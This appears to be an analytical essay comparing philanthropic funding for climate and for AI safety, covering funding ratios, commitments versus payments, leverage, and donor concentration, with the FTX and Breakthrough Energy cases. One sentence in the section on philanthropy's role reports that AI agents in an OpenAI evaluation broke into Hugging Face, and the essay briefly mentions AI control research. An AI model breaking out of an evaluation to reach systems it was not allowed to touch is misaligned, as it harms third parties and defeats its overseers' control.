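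Totals for AI safety giving often include political money. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from 2024, reports that SFF gave $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.6 million to the Center's political Action Fund. Both sums would normally appear in SFF's total. To match the climate count, an AI safety count would include grants for lobbying and public campaigns but exclude any money for elections.

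### Targets that are not yet grants

Most of the 2026 column was still a forecast when Manifund published it, and such forecasts can be too low or too high. SFF expected to give between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, then recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that the foundation seems never to have given the money and that the plan no longer appears on its website.

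A more cautious total uses only what each funder has already done or nearly done:

- Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences stay at their 2025 levels, which removes $220 million. Schmidt Sciences had closed three calls for proposals by November but had announced no winners.
- The OpenAI Foundation counts for the $130 million it was finalising in June, which removes $120 million.
- Astralis counts for the $60 million it said it had raised by August, which removes $40 million.
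- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund counts for the $25 million that Trace estimates, which removes $15 million.

That leaves about $1.46 billion, or $1.33 billion without the OpenAI Foundation. Both figures still assume Coefficient Giving will reach $1 billion. Its August commitments make that plausible, and in *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, a staff member also expects about $1 billion from Good Ventures for AI in 2026, plus more from other donors Coefficient Giving advises.

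### A three-year grant as commitment and as payments

The table shows how much of Coefficient Giving's $68 million grant to Epoch AI counts toward each year's total, assuming equal monthly payments over three years from October 2026.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as a commitment | $68.0 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Counted as payments | $5.7 million | $22.7 million | $22.7 million | $17.0 million |

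Counting the whole commitment in 2026 would show enormous growth for Epoch AI that year, followed by three years without any support. Counting payments by year gives a more realistic picture. Coefficient Giving says the new grant is more than double its total support for Epoch AI over the previous four years, so that support averaged less than $8.5 million a year. The new grant averages $22.7 million a year, at least 2.7 times as much, which fits Epoch AI's plan to roughly triple its capacity. Counting the full $68 million in one year would suggest at least an eightfold increase.

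The 2025 figures also count multi-year grants in full. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that sum as the research organisation's funding commitments for 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, $28.7 million of it is a single three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, worth about $9.6 million a year. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot also runs for three years. Together the two grants add $54 million to that year's commitments but provide about $18 million a year.

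Coefficient Giving doesn't publish yearly payments for its whole AI programme. If it paid half of each year's commitments immediately and half the following year, its AI safety payments would be about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. The total for all thirteen funders would then fall to about $417 million for 2025 and $1.53 billion for 2026, with the other funders' figures unchanged.

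## Choosing the right ratio

The ratio of climate giving to AI safety giving can be 3 to 1 or 95 to 1, depending on the years and definitions used. Using the same years and definitions for both causes removes much of that spread. The donor then has to decide whether to compare gifts alone, since governments, companies and households also pay for work on both problems.

### Both counts on one basis

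The table divides climate giving in 2024, the latest year with a total, by each of eight counts of AI safety giving. The column for all climate giving uses ClimateWorks' range of $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion, and the last column uses Menon and Dooley's figure of $6 billion for climate giving by foundations.

| AI safety giving | Amount | All climate giving | Foundations only |
|---|---|---|---|
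| 2024, partial count | $193–250 million | 47–95 to 1 | 24–31 to 1 |
| 2025, commitments | $566 million | 21–33 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 2025, payments | about $417 million | 28–44 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 2025, with biosecurity and Humanity AI | $731 million | 16–25 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 2026 expected, commitments | $1.85 billion | 6–10 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 2026 expected, payments | about $1.53 billion | 8–12 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
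| 2026, cautious count | $1.46 billion | 8–13 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2026 expected, with biosecurity and Humanity AI | $2.10 billion | 6–9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Only the 2024 row compares climate and AI safety giving in the same year, and its AI figure is the least reliable. The $193 million is McAleese's total after replacing his figure for Coefficient Giving with its own and removing government and company money. The $250 million also allows for SFF grants he may have missed and about $30 million from Longview. Longview more than doubled its giving in 2025, according to a staff member's post cited by Manifund. A claim that climate receives at least 50 times as much as AI safety was therefore reasonable for 2024, but that ratio is several times too high for 2026.

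The other rows compare climate giving in 2024 with AI safety giving in later years. Climate giving seems to have held steady or grown since 2024, and any growth makes these ratios too low. If it grew by 10% a year for two years, the 2026 ratio on commitments would be 8–12 to 1 for all climate giving and about 4 to 1 for foundations. If it grew by 30% a year, as foundation giving did in 2024, the ratios would be 11–17 to 1 and 5 to 1. In both cases, the growth in AI safety giving between 2025 and 2026 changes the ratio more than the mismatch in years does.

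Setting AI safety commitments against climate payments also biases the ratio downwards. The payment rows correct for this, but only for Coefficient Giving's grants.

That correction may be too small. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a September 2026 Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund. If the foundation pays out its AI safety grants at the same rate, only about $60 million of the $250 million in the 2026 count will reach grantees this year. Payments from all thirteen funders would then be about $1.34 billion, and all climate giving would be 9–14 times that amount.

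Government climate finance has a similar gap between promises and payments. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) matches rich countries' promises to developing countries with the payments made against them. It finds $60.4 billion in payments for 2024, or 59% of the $101.6 billion in official statistics. This is public money, much of it for construction projects that take years, so the percentage may not carry over to research grants. If AI safety giving did fall short by the same proportion, the 2026 total would drop to $1.1 billion and the ratio would rise to 11–17 to 1.

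The bias will reverse if AI safety donors start to commit less new money. Payments on the grants they signed in 2026 will continue into 2027 and beyond, so a count of new commitments will then understate the field's funding.

The foundation column is still the better match, although Longview and Astralis distribute gifts from wealthy individuals, whom ClimateWorks counts separately. Excluding Longview and Astralis from the 2026 total raises the foundation ratio from 3.2 to 3.9. A donor who wants one ratio for each year can compare foundations' climate giving with AI safety payments, which gives about 14 to 1 for 2025 and about 4 to 1 for 2026. The 2026 ratio depends on forecasts coming true.

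### The case for comparing gifts with gifts

A donor's $1 million joins the pool of charitable money, which pays for things that other money rarely buys. Households spent $111 billion on battery-electric cars in 2024, according to *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, the Climate Policy Initiative's full count of climate finance (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). That spending doesn't pay for lawsuits against coal plants, so including it in the comparison would make a climate law group that is short of money look much better funded than it is.

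People who run foundations describe their role this way. In the World Economic Forum's *What is climate philanthropy* (2023), Helen Mountford of ClimateWorks says that public money has to go through long, complicated processes before it reaches a project, and argues that philanthropy does best when it is "catalytic". In the Forum's *How philanthropy can serve as a catalyst for climate and nature solutions* (2026), Aileen Lee, president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, argues that patient, flexible and risk-tolerant money can remove bottlenecks that governments and companies are badly placed to deal with.

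In an interview by Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger argues that philanthropy should fund causes that have a strong ethical case but wouldn't win a majority vote and have no clear market. On AI, he expects governments to move too slowly and doesn't want companies to regulate themselves.

All three make their living from philanthropy, and their description of it fits some gifts better than others. The book chapter *Philanthropy as a Catalyst for Private Finance of Climate Solutions* describes philanthropy as "notably reluctant" to fund climate work, despite its supposed willingness to take risks. Development philanthropy has historically favored health and education, which are often less risky and complex. A donor therefore can't assume that a gift does something unusual just because it is philanthropic.

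Another argument is practical: totals for all spending also depend heavily on definitions. Abraham and colleagues count the full price of an electric car as climate finance, whereas the International Energy Agency (IEA) counts only the extra cost of an efficient vehicle. Their figures for transport in 2024 are $492 billion and $312 billion, a difference 30 times what foundations gave to all climate mitigation. For electricity grids, Abraham and colleagues count $1 billion and the IEA counts $388 billion. Without the IEA's fossil fuel figure, the two grand totals are within about 1% of each other, but only because large differences happen to cancel.

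### The case for counting everyone's money

How much good the next dollar does depends on what remains to be done, regardless of who did the rest. Abraham and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity from solar panels fell by about 90% and the cost of battery storage by 93%. Most new large renewable projects are now cheaper than new fossil fuel plants. Charity supplied very little of the money for those projects. A donor who looked only at charitable giving could conclude that building solar farms is neglected, even though banks and power companies are already competing to do it.

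80,000 Hours' definition of neglectedness covers all direct spending, so climate looks far better funded under it than it does by the giving ratio. Climate finance from all sources was $2,008 billion in 2024. That is more than 1,000 times expected AI safety giving in 2026, not counting AI safety spending by companies and governments. Companies and governments would have to spend about $18 billion a year on AI safety to bring the ratio down to 100 to 1, well above any amount they have announced.

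The objection to the giving ratio strengthens the case for AI safety less than it seems to, because the thousandfold ratio compares a very wide category of climate spending with a narrow category of AI safety spending. Most of the climate money is ordinary investment. A company that builds a wind farm expects to sell the electricity, and a family that buys an electric car gets the use of it. An equally broad count for AI would have to include what companies spend to make their products reliable enough to sell, and nobody has a good rule for how much of that is safety work.

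Climate funders can answer that even $2 trillion is far too little. Abraham and colleagues estimate that mitigation needs an average of $7.8 trillion a year from 2025 to 2030, about four times what the world spent in 2024. This shows the scale of the problem but not what another $1 million would do, because much of the shortfall is in investments that a charity could never pay for. There is also no comparable estimate of need for AI safety.

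The argument for counting everyone's money is right in principle, because other people's work changes what a gift can achieve, but it is weakened by the assumption that every dollar has the same effect. More government or company money leaves the donor less to do in some areas and makes the donor's work more valuable in others.

### Philanthropy's role in climate finance

Climate giving equalled 0.6% to 0.9% of all climate finance in 2024, and foundation giving equalled 0.3%. Both shares are slightly imprecise because Abraham and colleagues count investment when investors commit it, whereas ClimateWorks counts payments. Philanthropy is so small beside the other sources that Abraham and colleagues put it under "other", with institutional investors, export credit agencies and a few more. The whole category came to $24 billion.

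Philanthropy can still matter because public policy directs so much of the rest of climate funding. Commercial banks and other financial institutions more than doubled their yearly climate investment between 2019 and 2024, to $572 billion. Abraham and colleagues attribute this partly to policy and partly to better economics and standard contracts. They note that large private investment coincided with carbon pricing and building standards in the European Union, and with India's solar and green hydrogen programmes.

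A change in policy can also reduce investment. In 2025 China's reform of renewable power prices created uncertainty for investors, and the country's climate investment fell sharply. Abraham and colleagues cite a BloombergNEF estimate that worldwide investment in renewable energy dropped by 9.5% that year, mostly because of China. A drop of that size from their figure of $899 billion for renewable power in 2024 would be about $85 billion, or 14 times what all foundations give to climate causes each year.

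This is why advocacy and policy analysis take up so much of climate philanthropy. If foundations' $6 billion raised total climate finance by just 0.3%, it would bring in as much money as it cost. But an increase that small would be almost impossible to measure, because climate finance grew by 6% in 2024 and there were many other reasons for that growth. Philanthropy's small share therefore shows how much money donors could influence, but it isn't evidence that they have done so.

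About 85% of climate finance in 2024 was spent in the country it came from. A donor who wants to influence it usually has to work on national laws, utilities and banks, one country at a time. Global spending is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular campaign is short of money. A group seeking a clean electricity law in Indonesia gets no money from China's investment in wind farms, though it may benefit from the lower price of Chinese turbines.

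### Philanthropy's role in AI safety

In AI safety, philanthropy pays directly for much of the work outside companies and governments. After AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the attack. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Smith. Berger says this kind of organisation clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Redwood is his own grantee, but its dependence on large grants makes the claim plausible.

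Companies also pay for outside research. The largest example in Manifund's bulletin is Nvidia's gift of computing power to British researchers, which Nvidia values at $50 million a year. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, has committed $5 million for safety research in the United States and Britain. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could well be more. Philanthropy's share of all AI safety spending is therefore unknown, unlike its share of climate finance.

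Government money goes partly through institutes that test AI models and partly through research grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control, but not all of it is government money. The project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the philanthropic funders in Manifund's table, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Adding the whole project to philanthropic giving would therefore count some money twice, and the backers haven't published how much each gave.

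DARPA and the National Science Foundation, two US government research agencies, run a programme called AI Forge. It offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year of work on understanding and controlling AI models. A university laboratory could use such a grant much as it would use one from a foundation.

Philanthropy has a more distinctive role in work that has to be independent. A company can pay for excellent safety research, but the public has reason to doubt its verdict on its own product. Astralis accepts no money from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures give away their shares in AI companies so that they have no financial stake in firms their policy grants might affect. Even a large internal testing budget at an AI company is only a partial substitute for an independent test of a new model that a donor could fund.

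Philanthropy also pays to train people whom governments may later employ. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that charities can develop experts before regulators are ready to hire them. A gift would fund the training, and public money would later fund the jobs. The gift has less value if governments never hire these people, or if AI companies outbid governments for them.

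### When other money replaces the gift

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a fund that finances solar farms, and banks would otherwise have supplied $800,000 of that money. The gift adds only $200,000 to the solar farms' funding. The banks can now lend their $800,000 elsewhere, and if a quarter of it goes to other clean energy projects, those projects gain another $200,000. The donor's $1 million has then increased clean energy finance by $400,000.

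This is most likely where an investment is already profitable. Nearly 95% of mitigation finance goes to energy, transport and buildings, where many technologies are mature. Abraham and colleagues advise public funders not to compete with private capital there. The same advice applies to donors who finance projects, but not to those who campaign for better rules in those sectors, because banks rarely pay for such campaigns.

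In AI safety, a gift can replace company money if it pays for research that companies need for their own products. For example, a company that sells software agents has to stop them from deleting customers' files. If a charity pays for research on that problem and the company would have solved it a year later, the gift makes the solution available a year sooner. The charity's research may also be published when the company would have kept its method secret, and this would help its competitors' customers too.

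Because of Nvidia's offer, a donor who buys computing time for a British laboratory working on the safety of AI agents may be paying for something the laboratory could get free. If the laboratory uses the savings to hire another researcher, the donor has in effect paid for the researcher. This could be a better result than the donor intended, but the donor should ask for the laboratory's whole budget before deciding what the gift is for.

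Replacement can happen through people as well as money. If a grant lets a charity hire a researcher from a government institute that already struggles to keep staff, funding data would show the new grant but not the institute's loss. The good done by the grant is the difference in value between the researcher's work in the two jobs, plus whatever the institute achieves with the salary it no longer pays.

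Government climate funding can also disappear. Rivera and colleagues found that countries which have since cut their aid budgets, or plan to, provided 64% of the climate finance that governments gave directly in 2024. Direct payments that year came to $32.1 billion, so about $20 billion came from those countries if the 64% also holds for payments. A 10% cut would remove about $2 billion, a third of what foundations give worldwide. Philanthropy couldn't replace that, but a donor might save one good project that would otherwise close. However, governments may find it easier to withdraw funding once donors have shown that they will step in.

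### When other money multiplies the gift

The South East Asia Clean Energy Facility (SEACEF), which invests early in clean energy companies, is a favourable example. According to the World Economic Forum's *Climate finance needs new ideas* (2023), SEACEF committed money to Xurya, an Indonesian rooftop solar company, in August 2020. By January 2022 Xurya had raised $21.5 million, 20 times the facility's first investment. The Japanese trading company Mitsui also became a shareholder.

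Claims about such leverage range from less than $1 to $30 of other money per dollar. The figures for blended finance, which combines public or charitable money with commercial investment, come from Convergence, a network that tracks such deals.

| Kind of money | Other money per $1 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Public climate finance for developing countries, 2024 | $0.29 | Private finance mobilised |
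| Development agencies in blended finance | $1.50 | Private investment |
| Commercial investors in blended finance | $1.90 | Private investment |
| SEACEF | over $8 | Private investment |
| Equity that absorbs early risk | about $9 | Total project equity |
| The same equity | about $30 | All capital spending over the project's life |

The lowest ratio comes from OECD data reported in WAM's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Of the $136.7 billion in climate finance that rich countries provided and mobilised for developing countries in 2024, $30.5 billion was private, or 29 cents for each dollar from other sources. Much of the public money was not meant to attract investors, especially in the poorest countries, so the ratio is too low for a fund designed to attract them. It is still a useful check against assuming that the best deals are typical.

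The two highest ratios come from an analysis of more than 70 transactions that Abraham and colleagues cite. If the analysis covers only deals that went ahead, it leaves out early investments that attracted no other investors, and the average across all attempts would be lower. Both ratios describe the same dollar of equity, and the larger one is larger only because it also counts loans and all later spending. Comparing one fund's equity ratio with another's capital spending ratio would therefore mislead a donor.

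Even an accurate ratio counts some money that would have come anyway. Suppose SEACEF invests $1 million and private investors add $8 million. If SEACEF's money caused all of the private investment, it raised total investment by $9 million, but if it caused only a tenth, the increase was $1.8 million. The facility would report leverage of 8 to 1 in both cases. The price of solar panels was falling while Xurya grew, so part of the company's later funding probably didn't depend on SEACEF.

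Many of the best-known examples are also loans or investments, which ClimateWorks leaves out of climate giving. In ImpactAlpha's *Catalytic Capital*, the Packard Foundation describes $6.5 million in early, low-interest loans that helped SunFunder, a clean energy lender, build a track record and attract larger investors. When a borrower repays, the foundation can lend the money again, so its main cost is the interest it gave up and the risk it took, whereas a grant costs the full amount. A donor therefore can't use the leverage of such a loan to estimate the leverage of an ordinary grant.

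AI safety donors use matching offers for a similar purpose. Jaan Tallinn's tentative $10 million for Lightcone Commons' first round depended on other funders supplying another $10 million. If those funders would otherwise have spent their money outside AI safety, the offer brought another $10 million into the field. If they would have given it to other AI safety groups, the offer only changed who received it. Manifund reports that participants in BlueDot's incubator have raised more than $10 million from outside sources. Some of this may come from the same small group of AI safety funders, since BlueDot introduces its seed grantees to Coefficient Giving and Longview.

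A gift can have a larger multiplier when someone else puts the results to use. Redwood's methods for controlling an AI system can only prevent harm if a company that runs such systems adopts them. The company then pays for the engineers and computing power, which could cost far more than the original research. In this case, a bigger safety team at the company makes the gift more valuable, because the team can turn a paper into a working safeguard. Similarly, a large public budget gives a climate campaign more money to redirect. In both cases, the gift has no multiplier if the company or government ignores the work it funded.

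### Compare money that does the same job

When comparing funding in the two fields, the donor should count only money that could pay for the same work if the donor didn't, with about as good a result. Money that would put the result to use belongs in the estimate of the gift's impact. It strengthens the case for giving, but adding it to the funding total would make the gift seem less needed.

The table applies this rule to five possible gifts.

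| Gift | Count this money | Leave this money out |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a clean electricity law | Grants and company lobbying for the same law | Investment in power plants that would follow |
| Finance for a solar company | Banks, development banks and funds that back similar companies | Grants for climate advocacy |
| Independent tests of AI models | Grants and government testing | Most testing by the model's own developer |
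| Research on controlling AI systems | Grants, government research money and company research on the same problem | What companies spend to run the finished safeguards |
| Computing time for British research on AI agents | Grants for computing and Nvidia's offer | Computing that companies use to build products |

A donor choosing between a climate campaign and an independent AI testing group can reasonably start with the ratio of climate foundation giving to AI safety payments, which is about 4 to 1 for 2026. The true ratio may be higher because clean energy companies also lobby for climate laws, but including government testing of AI models would lower it.

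If the AI organisation does technical research, company research matters more. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies spend about $1.53 billion on similar research, as much as all thirteen funders are expected to pay out in 2026. Including the companies' spending would halve the ratio from 4:1 to 2:1, unless companies and governments also fund the climate work in question. The donor can ask a safety researcher at an AI company whether anyone there is already working on the problem. If several teams are, a large gap in charitable giving is weak evidence that the research needs another donor.

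## How much depends on a few donors

The ratios so far don't account for how many donors supply the money. If a field gets $1 billion from one foundation, rather than $10 million from each of a hundred, one team of grantmakers can decide which approaches anyone tries, and a change of plan at that foundation can close most of the field's organisations.

### Measuring concentration

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's share of sales and adding up the squares. The same sum works for donors' shares of funding, and 1 divided by that sum is the effective number of funders. If ten funders each give 10%, the squares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If one of the ten gives 91% and the others give 1% each, the squares add up to 0.829 and the effective number is 1.2.

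The table applies this to Manifund's list of AI safety funders.

| Funder | Share in 2025 | Share squared | Expected share in 2026 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 72.2% | 0.522 | 54.0% | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0% | 0 | 13.5% | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 10.6% | 0.011 | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 6.2% | 0.004 | 3.5% | 0.001 |
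| Macroscopic | 5.3% | 0.003 | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| All others | 5.7% | 0.001 | 7.5% | 0.001 |
| **Sum of squares** | | **0.541** | | **0.330** |
| **Effective number of funders** | | **1.85** | | **3.03** |

The effective number of funders in 2026 is therefore about three, although thirteen are listed. Coefficient Giving accounts for 88% of the sum of squared shares, so adding small funders missing from the list would barely change the result. With one funder giving 54% of the money, the effective number couldn't exceed 3.4 even if thousands of people supplied the rest.

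The rise from 1.85 to 3 is less secure than it looks, because it depends on what the other funders plan to give.

| Assumption | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 2025, using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million | 2.0 |
| 2026, cautious count of money already given or nearly given | 2.1 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 2.4 |
| 2026, with $150 million of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion going to biosecurity | 3.4 |
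| 2026, with Longview at $350 million | 3.3 |

Going by the first two rows, AI safety giving is almost as concentrated in 2026 as it was in 2025. The table includes a biosecurity row because Manifund's profile describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which may cover more than AI. The Longview row uses the forecast from an earlier version of Manifund's list. The list's current forecast is lower, at $200 million.

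### Donors behind more than one fund

Some of these funders share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, also pays for part of the 2026 rounds at SFF and Lightcone Commons, and Jaan Tallinn gives to both. Grouping this money by donor lowers the effective number for 2026 only from 3.0 to 2.9, because the shared funds are small. The result is the same whether or not Coefficient Giving's $1 billion already includes Moskovitz's extra gifts.

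Grouping by donor is right for estimating what would happen if Moskovitz stopped giving. It is less suitable for counting how many people judge the projects, because twelve part-time recommenders, rather than Coefficient Giving's staff, choose the grants in SFF's round. SFF also gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each to make faster grants.

Yet the same advisers appear at several funds. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. These overlaps make the field's judgement more concentrated than a list of separate funds would suggest, though nobody can say precisely by how much.

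### Concentration in climate giving

ClimateWorks' totals combine more than 90 foundations, so they don't show each foundation's share, which this calculation needs. An exact figure would require data on climate payments in the same year, under the same definition, for the Bezos Earth Fund, Bloomberg Philanthropies, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, the IKEA, Hewlett and Packard foundations, the Sequoia Climate Foundation and dozens of others.

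Even so, the effective number can never be lower than one divided by the largest funder's share. Foundations gave $6 billion to climate in 2024, so for climate's effective number to be as low as 3, one foundation would have had to give at least a third of the total, or $2 billion. The Rockefeller Foundation's pledge of $200 million a year is a tenth of that $2 billion. If the largest foundation gave $1 billion, the effective number would be at least 6.

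The true figure is probably well above the minimum. If, for example, five foundations gave $600 million each and 85 others split the remaining $3 billion equally, the effective number would be about 19. So climate giving is almost certainly less concentrated than AI safety giving, though this calculation is too rough to give an exact multiple.

A specialty can also rely on one donor even when the cause as a whole does not. Founders Pledge says Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organisation, was the largest funder of energy innovation policy until it left the field. A group working on that policy could have been as dependent on one donor as many AI safety groups are.

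### What a dominant funder changes

When one funder supplies most of a field's money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI had raised the value of technical safety research. It credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund with supporting some of this work in the meantime. Without a second funder, the researchers doing that work might have had to wait or find other jobs.

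Organisations also adapt to the funder they expect to ask. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations. It listed the initiatives it wanted to fund and offered grants that could eventually exceed $200 million. A founder who needs that much money has good reason to pick an idea from the list. This is useful if the list is right, but it makes founders less likely to pursue good ideas that aren't on it.

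Even uncertainty about the funder's standards can discourage new organisations. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced higher standards in early 2023, a forum commenter connected with the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship wrote that not knowing the new standard made the incubator more hesitant to start organisations that would need Open Philanthropy's money. The commenter found it easier to predict what funders would support in global health.

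The size of a possible withdrawal matters most to existing organisations. If Coefficient Giving halved its expected $1 billion, the other twelve funders would have to give 59% more to replace the lost money. If a climate foundation that gives $600 million halved its budget, the other foundations could replace the lost money by giving about 6% more.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year on work to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023).

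FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Some university researchers never received money they were counting on, and others tried to repay grants without waiting to be ordered to.

Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, then paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, although it kept its existing promises and still made some urgent grants. Holden Karnofsky, who announced the pause, explained that FTX's former grantees would now be competing for Open Philanthropy's money. Its own capital had also shrunk, partly because the price of Meta shares had fallen. The effective number of funders doesn't account for how likely funders are to lose money at the same time.

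Karnofsky then had to decide how much to raise the standard for grants. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, and he merged their lists and added some grants that FTX's funders had made. He compared the ranking with the amount Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its money was to last 20 to 50 years.

In Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, Karnofsky reported that about 40% of the organisation's own spending in those 18 months would have met the new standard outright, and another 30% would have met it under certain conditions. His best single estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55%. He wrote that the rest weren't necessarily bad grants, and he expected total funding to stay level or rise. But a grantee with no other large funder to ask could have to close if it fell below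 Open Philanthropy's new standard.

Grantees who lost FTX funding could apply to Open Philanthropy, but in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, it promised only to judge them by its usual standards. Forum readers disagreed about how much of the work should be funded. One argued that the people, ideas and vetting were still there, so each extra dollar should do more good than usual. Another thought the weakest FTX projects should close, perhaps with three months of money to help staff find other work. Both could be right, because a donor with cash in late 2022 had an unusual choice of projects but needed some way to tell the strong ones from the weak.

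### Breakthrough Energy's exit

In February 2025, Breakthrough Energy warned many of its climate grantees that it would not renew their support, according to a Heatmap report reproduced in Hot Air's *Bill Gates Cuts Staff at His Climate Change Lobbying Group* (2025). In March it closed its policy and advocacy office. Heatmap's *The Bill Gates Era of Climate Giving Has Ended* reports that this affected more than three dozen employees in the United States and Europe.

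The New York Times reporter David Gelles (2025) attributes the decision to politics. People familiar with Gates's thinking told him that Gates expected the American policy team to have little influence while Republicans held Congress and the White House. The team was also one of the most expensive parts of the organisation. Gates's reasons may have been sound for his own giving, but they were not evidence that the grantees' work had become worse.

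The closure hurt a few specialties most. Breakthrough supported every kind of zero-carbon energy, including nuclear power and carbon capture, which many environmental groups oppose or ignore. The energy team at Third Way, a centrist think tank, relied on Breakthrough for part of its budget.

The policy staff got replacement money within a month. Founders Pledge's $3.5 million for the Innovation Initiative let former Breakthrough staff keep coordinating energy innovation groups during federal budget cuts. Founders Pledge later made a larger grant to DEPLOY/US, which supports conservative climate groups, and included $600,000 to replace Breakthrough money. In October 2025, Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, announced plans for another grant (*Innovation Initiative*, 2025).

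By then the Innovation Initiative was part of the Clean Economy Project, a new policy group set up by former Breakthrough staff. Axios' *Bill Gates vets launch group aiming to boost cleantech policy* (2025) reports that the group has ten employees, a multimillion-dollar budget and roughly ten funders, whom the group doesn't name. Having ten funders would be much safer than having one if their gifts were similar in size, but outsiders can't tell whether they are without knowing the amounts.

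The recovery was only partial. Ten employees can't do all the work of more than three dozen, and a new policy group doesn't pay the staff of organisations that lost Breakthrough grants. Breakthrough also kept shrinking. Its investment programmes survived the March 2025 cuts, but Bloomberg's *Bill Gates’ Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026) reports that one of them, a fund of more than $1 billion for first-of-a-kind clean technology projects, has stopped making new investments.

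Concentration explains only part of the difference between the two cases. FTX's grantees lost money without warning and faced possible legal claims, whereas Breakthrough remained solvent. Still, a climate funder that had not relied on Gates could act within weeks, while the main alternative funder to FTX had to protect its own budget first.

### Advantages of one expert funder

A large funder can make big decisions quickly and take responsibility for a whole field. Open Philanthropy adopted a new standard within about two months of FTX's collapse, and it could compare AI projects because it had studied many of them. Dozens of small donors would have had to share that information first or each repeat the same investigation.

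*AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member recruiting for its AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of that money depends on a tiny number of advisers who can find and check opportunities. If this description is right, many new donors will follow the same advisers, so the number of funders will grow faster than the number of independent opinions.

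Having many small funders also makes more work for applicants. The new initiative grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for its first $1 million and gave 33 projects about $30,000 each, according to Manifund. An organisation that needs $1 million could spend months piecing together grants of that size. Shared applications, such as those run by SFF and Lightcone Commons, reduce the work, but SFF's chief executive acknowledged that its 2026 process, its first for more than one funder, had caused confusion and delayed decisions.

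Another risk is funding projects that might do harm. If ten funders decide independently, such a project needs only one of them to approve it, whereas a dominant funder's refusal usually stops it. SFF asked a panel of nine organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, to get some of the benefit of a shared view without giving anyone a veto.

These advantages depend on the funder having good judgement, and they shrink when it is wrong about a whole area. A field can keep most of the advantages by having one large expert funder and several smaller ones that can disagree with it.

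### What an additional independent donor can add

Coefficient Giving estimates that outside donors can find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last ones, and it gives four reasons. First, Good Ventures won't fund some work, such as that of certain conservative groups on AI policy. Second, policy groups need varied backers. Third, new donors can correct the largest funder's blind spots. Fourth, AI safety as a whole receives too little money for the size of the risk.

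The last reason supports giving to AI safety, but it doesn't support the multiplier. A shortage of money across the field makes Good Ventures' marginal grants more valuable too, so it gives an outside donor no advantage over Good Ventures.

The other reasons could produce a multiplier of that size, especially where a grantee limits how much it takes from one source. Suppose a policy group does *v* times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' last grants. An outside donor's dollar adds *v*. If it also lets the group accept another dollar from Good Ventures, moving that dollar from a last grant adds *v* − 1, for a total of 2*v* − 1. The donor's multiplier is then two if the group is 1.5 times as good as those last grants, and five if it is three times as good. Without the extra dollar from Good Ventures, the multiplier is just *v*, so the group has to be two times as good for a multiplier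 of two and five times as good for a multiplier of five.

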